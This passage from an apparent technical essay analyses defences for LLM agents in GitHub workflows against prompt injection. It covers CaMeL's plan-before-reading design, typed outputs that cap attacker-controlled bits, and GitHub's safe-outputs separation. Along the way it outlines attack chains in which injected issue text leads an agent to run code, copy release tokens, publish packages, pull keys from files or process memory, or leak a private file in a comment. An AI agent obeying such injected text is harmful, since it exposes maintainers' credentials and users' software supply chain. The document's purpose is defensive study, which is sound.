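In Cline's pipeline, *R0* would have included writing to the shared cache. The three remaining rounds would have added, in order, running code in the nightly release job, copying that job's tokens, and publishing a package. No round depends on which model the workflow uses, how the attacker words an issue, or the order in which the agent calls its tools, so the assumption addresses objections that otherwise have little in common.

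It is also why the assumption produces many false alarms. An agent with a token that can write to the repository could in principle rewrite every file, and a conservative map shows this even if the agent has spent a year correctly applying labels. Label creep likewise caused false alarms in two-thirds of Cai and colleagues' harmless control cases. For an agent with a command line, an open network and a powerful token, the map shows that anything could happen, so the maintainers learn little about what to fix first.

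Enforcing the assumption disrupts more work than reporting it, because a program then blocks every action that might be unsafe. Fides's policies, for example, roughly halved the number of office tasks that a basic agent completed. Defaults can have a similar effect. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* explains that in Agentic Workflows, a workflow triggered by a pull request ignores pull requests from forks unless the maintainer allows them. This default excludes the standard attacker and most honest newcomers.

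The assumption that an agent may do anything it can is workable when *R0* is small. If the agent can only choose one of five labels, even its worst choice is harmless, and analysts don't need to know how the model will react. Several designs are meant to shrink *R0* while keeping the agent useful.

### Deciding the steps before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and extracts the values that the program asks for. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call.

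For the labelling workflow, the program might look like this:

```
issue = read_issue(number)
label = ask_isolated_model(issue, choices = ["bug", "feature", "docs"])
apply_label(number, label)
```

The first model writes all three lines before anybody opens the issue. A stranger's text can affect which label comes back, but it can't add a fourth line or change the issue number, which comes from GitHub's event record. This also answers much of the objection about steps chosen at run time, because the graph for the run exists before any tainted text arrives and the interpreter can check the program against it.

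Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. This seven-point drop is modest for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model making good decisions.

The guarantee covers the choice of steps and the flow of data, but not whether the extracted values are true. If an attacker writes an issue that makes the isolated model return "docs" for a serious bug, the program runs as written and applies the wrong label. The design also suits some tasks much better than others. The steps for labelling an issue can be planned from the request alone, but the steps for fixing whatever an issue describes depend on what a stranger wrote. A maintainer who wants an agent to resolve issues has to either let outside text influence the plan or review the plan and approve it.

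### Typed outputs

The list of choices in the second line of that program defines a *typed output*, an answer that a program accepts only if it fits a form declared in advance. The form limits how much an attacker can convey through the model. If an output has *N* possible values, the attacker controls at most log₂ *N* bits each time the model answers.

| Permitted output | Possible values | Most that an attacker can control |
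|---|---:|---:|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of five labels | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| One of five labels for one of 20 issues | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| 200 characters of free text | 95²⁰⁰ | About 1,300 bits |

The limit holds for every model and every wording, so the analyst can list the possible outcomes instead of guessing how the model will behave. Considering what each of the five labels in the second row would do takes only a minute. The last row has too many possible outcomes to list, including shell commands, web addresses and persuasive prose.

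A single bit can decide whether a release goes ahead, so counting bits doesn't measure harm. The form also has to be as narrow as the task. Google's batch-triage example was too broad because it accepted any issue number. Even in an otherwise strict form, a single free-text field such as "reason" reopens the channel if a later step puts that field in a script or another prompt.

Fides gives some idea of how much work is lost, since its typed answers and variables together recovered only part of what its policies had blocked. The losses should be small for classification, which needs only a label, and large for summaries and replies, which need free text.

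### Separating reading from writing

GitHub Agentic Workflows applies the same idea to a whole job. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* defines the agent as a process in an untrusted context with read-only permissions on GitHub, so the agent can't post a comment itself. It can only submit a request of a declared type, such as creating an issue, and the framework stores the request until the agent has finished.

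Other software then examines the stored requests. It discards operation types the workflow's author didn't allow and limits the number of operations, such as three pull requests per run. It also screens the content, looks for secrets, and can remove web addresses. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that separate jobs, each with its own permissions, carry out the remaining requests. The agent never holds a token that can change the repository, so the conservative assumption yields a short list: the permitted operations, up to their limits, with whatever content remains after the checks.

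The framework also keeps credentials away from the agent. The agent runs in its own container, an isolated environment on the runner, and a firewall restricts which addresses it can reach. A proxy adds the key to the agent's requests to the language model, and a separate gateway holds the credentials for other tools. In the attacks on Gemini CLI and Claude Code Action, the agent found keys in files or in the memory of its own process. Here those keys are in other containers, so the agent would have to break the isolation between containers to reach them.

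GitHub acknowledges a trade-off between security and usefulness but doesn't quantify it. A coding agent needs compilers, scripts and project files, and copying all of them into a sealed container would mean opening the firewall to more addresses. GitHub therefore gives the agent read-only access to most of the runner's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. The agent keeps its tools, but the protection works only if someone has covered every folder that holds a secret. Delaying writes also makes the agent less useful. Nothing reaches GitHub until the agent exits, so it can't open a pull request, wait for the project's tests and correct its own mistakes in the same run.

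The separation limits what the agent can do directly, but the workflow's author decides what happens to the agent's requests. Depending on the configuration, later jobs can publish content or merge a pull request without human review. GitHub warns that custom steps and integrations need a separate security review. Reading remains a risk, because an agent without write access can still put what it has read into a permitted comment, as the GitLost workflow did with a private file.
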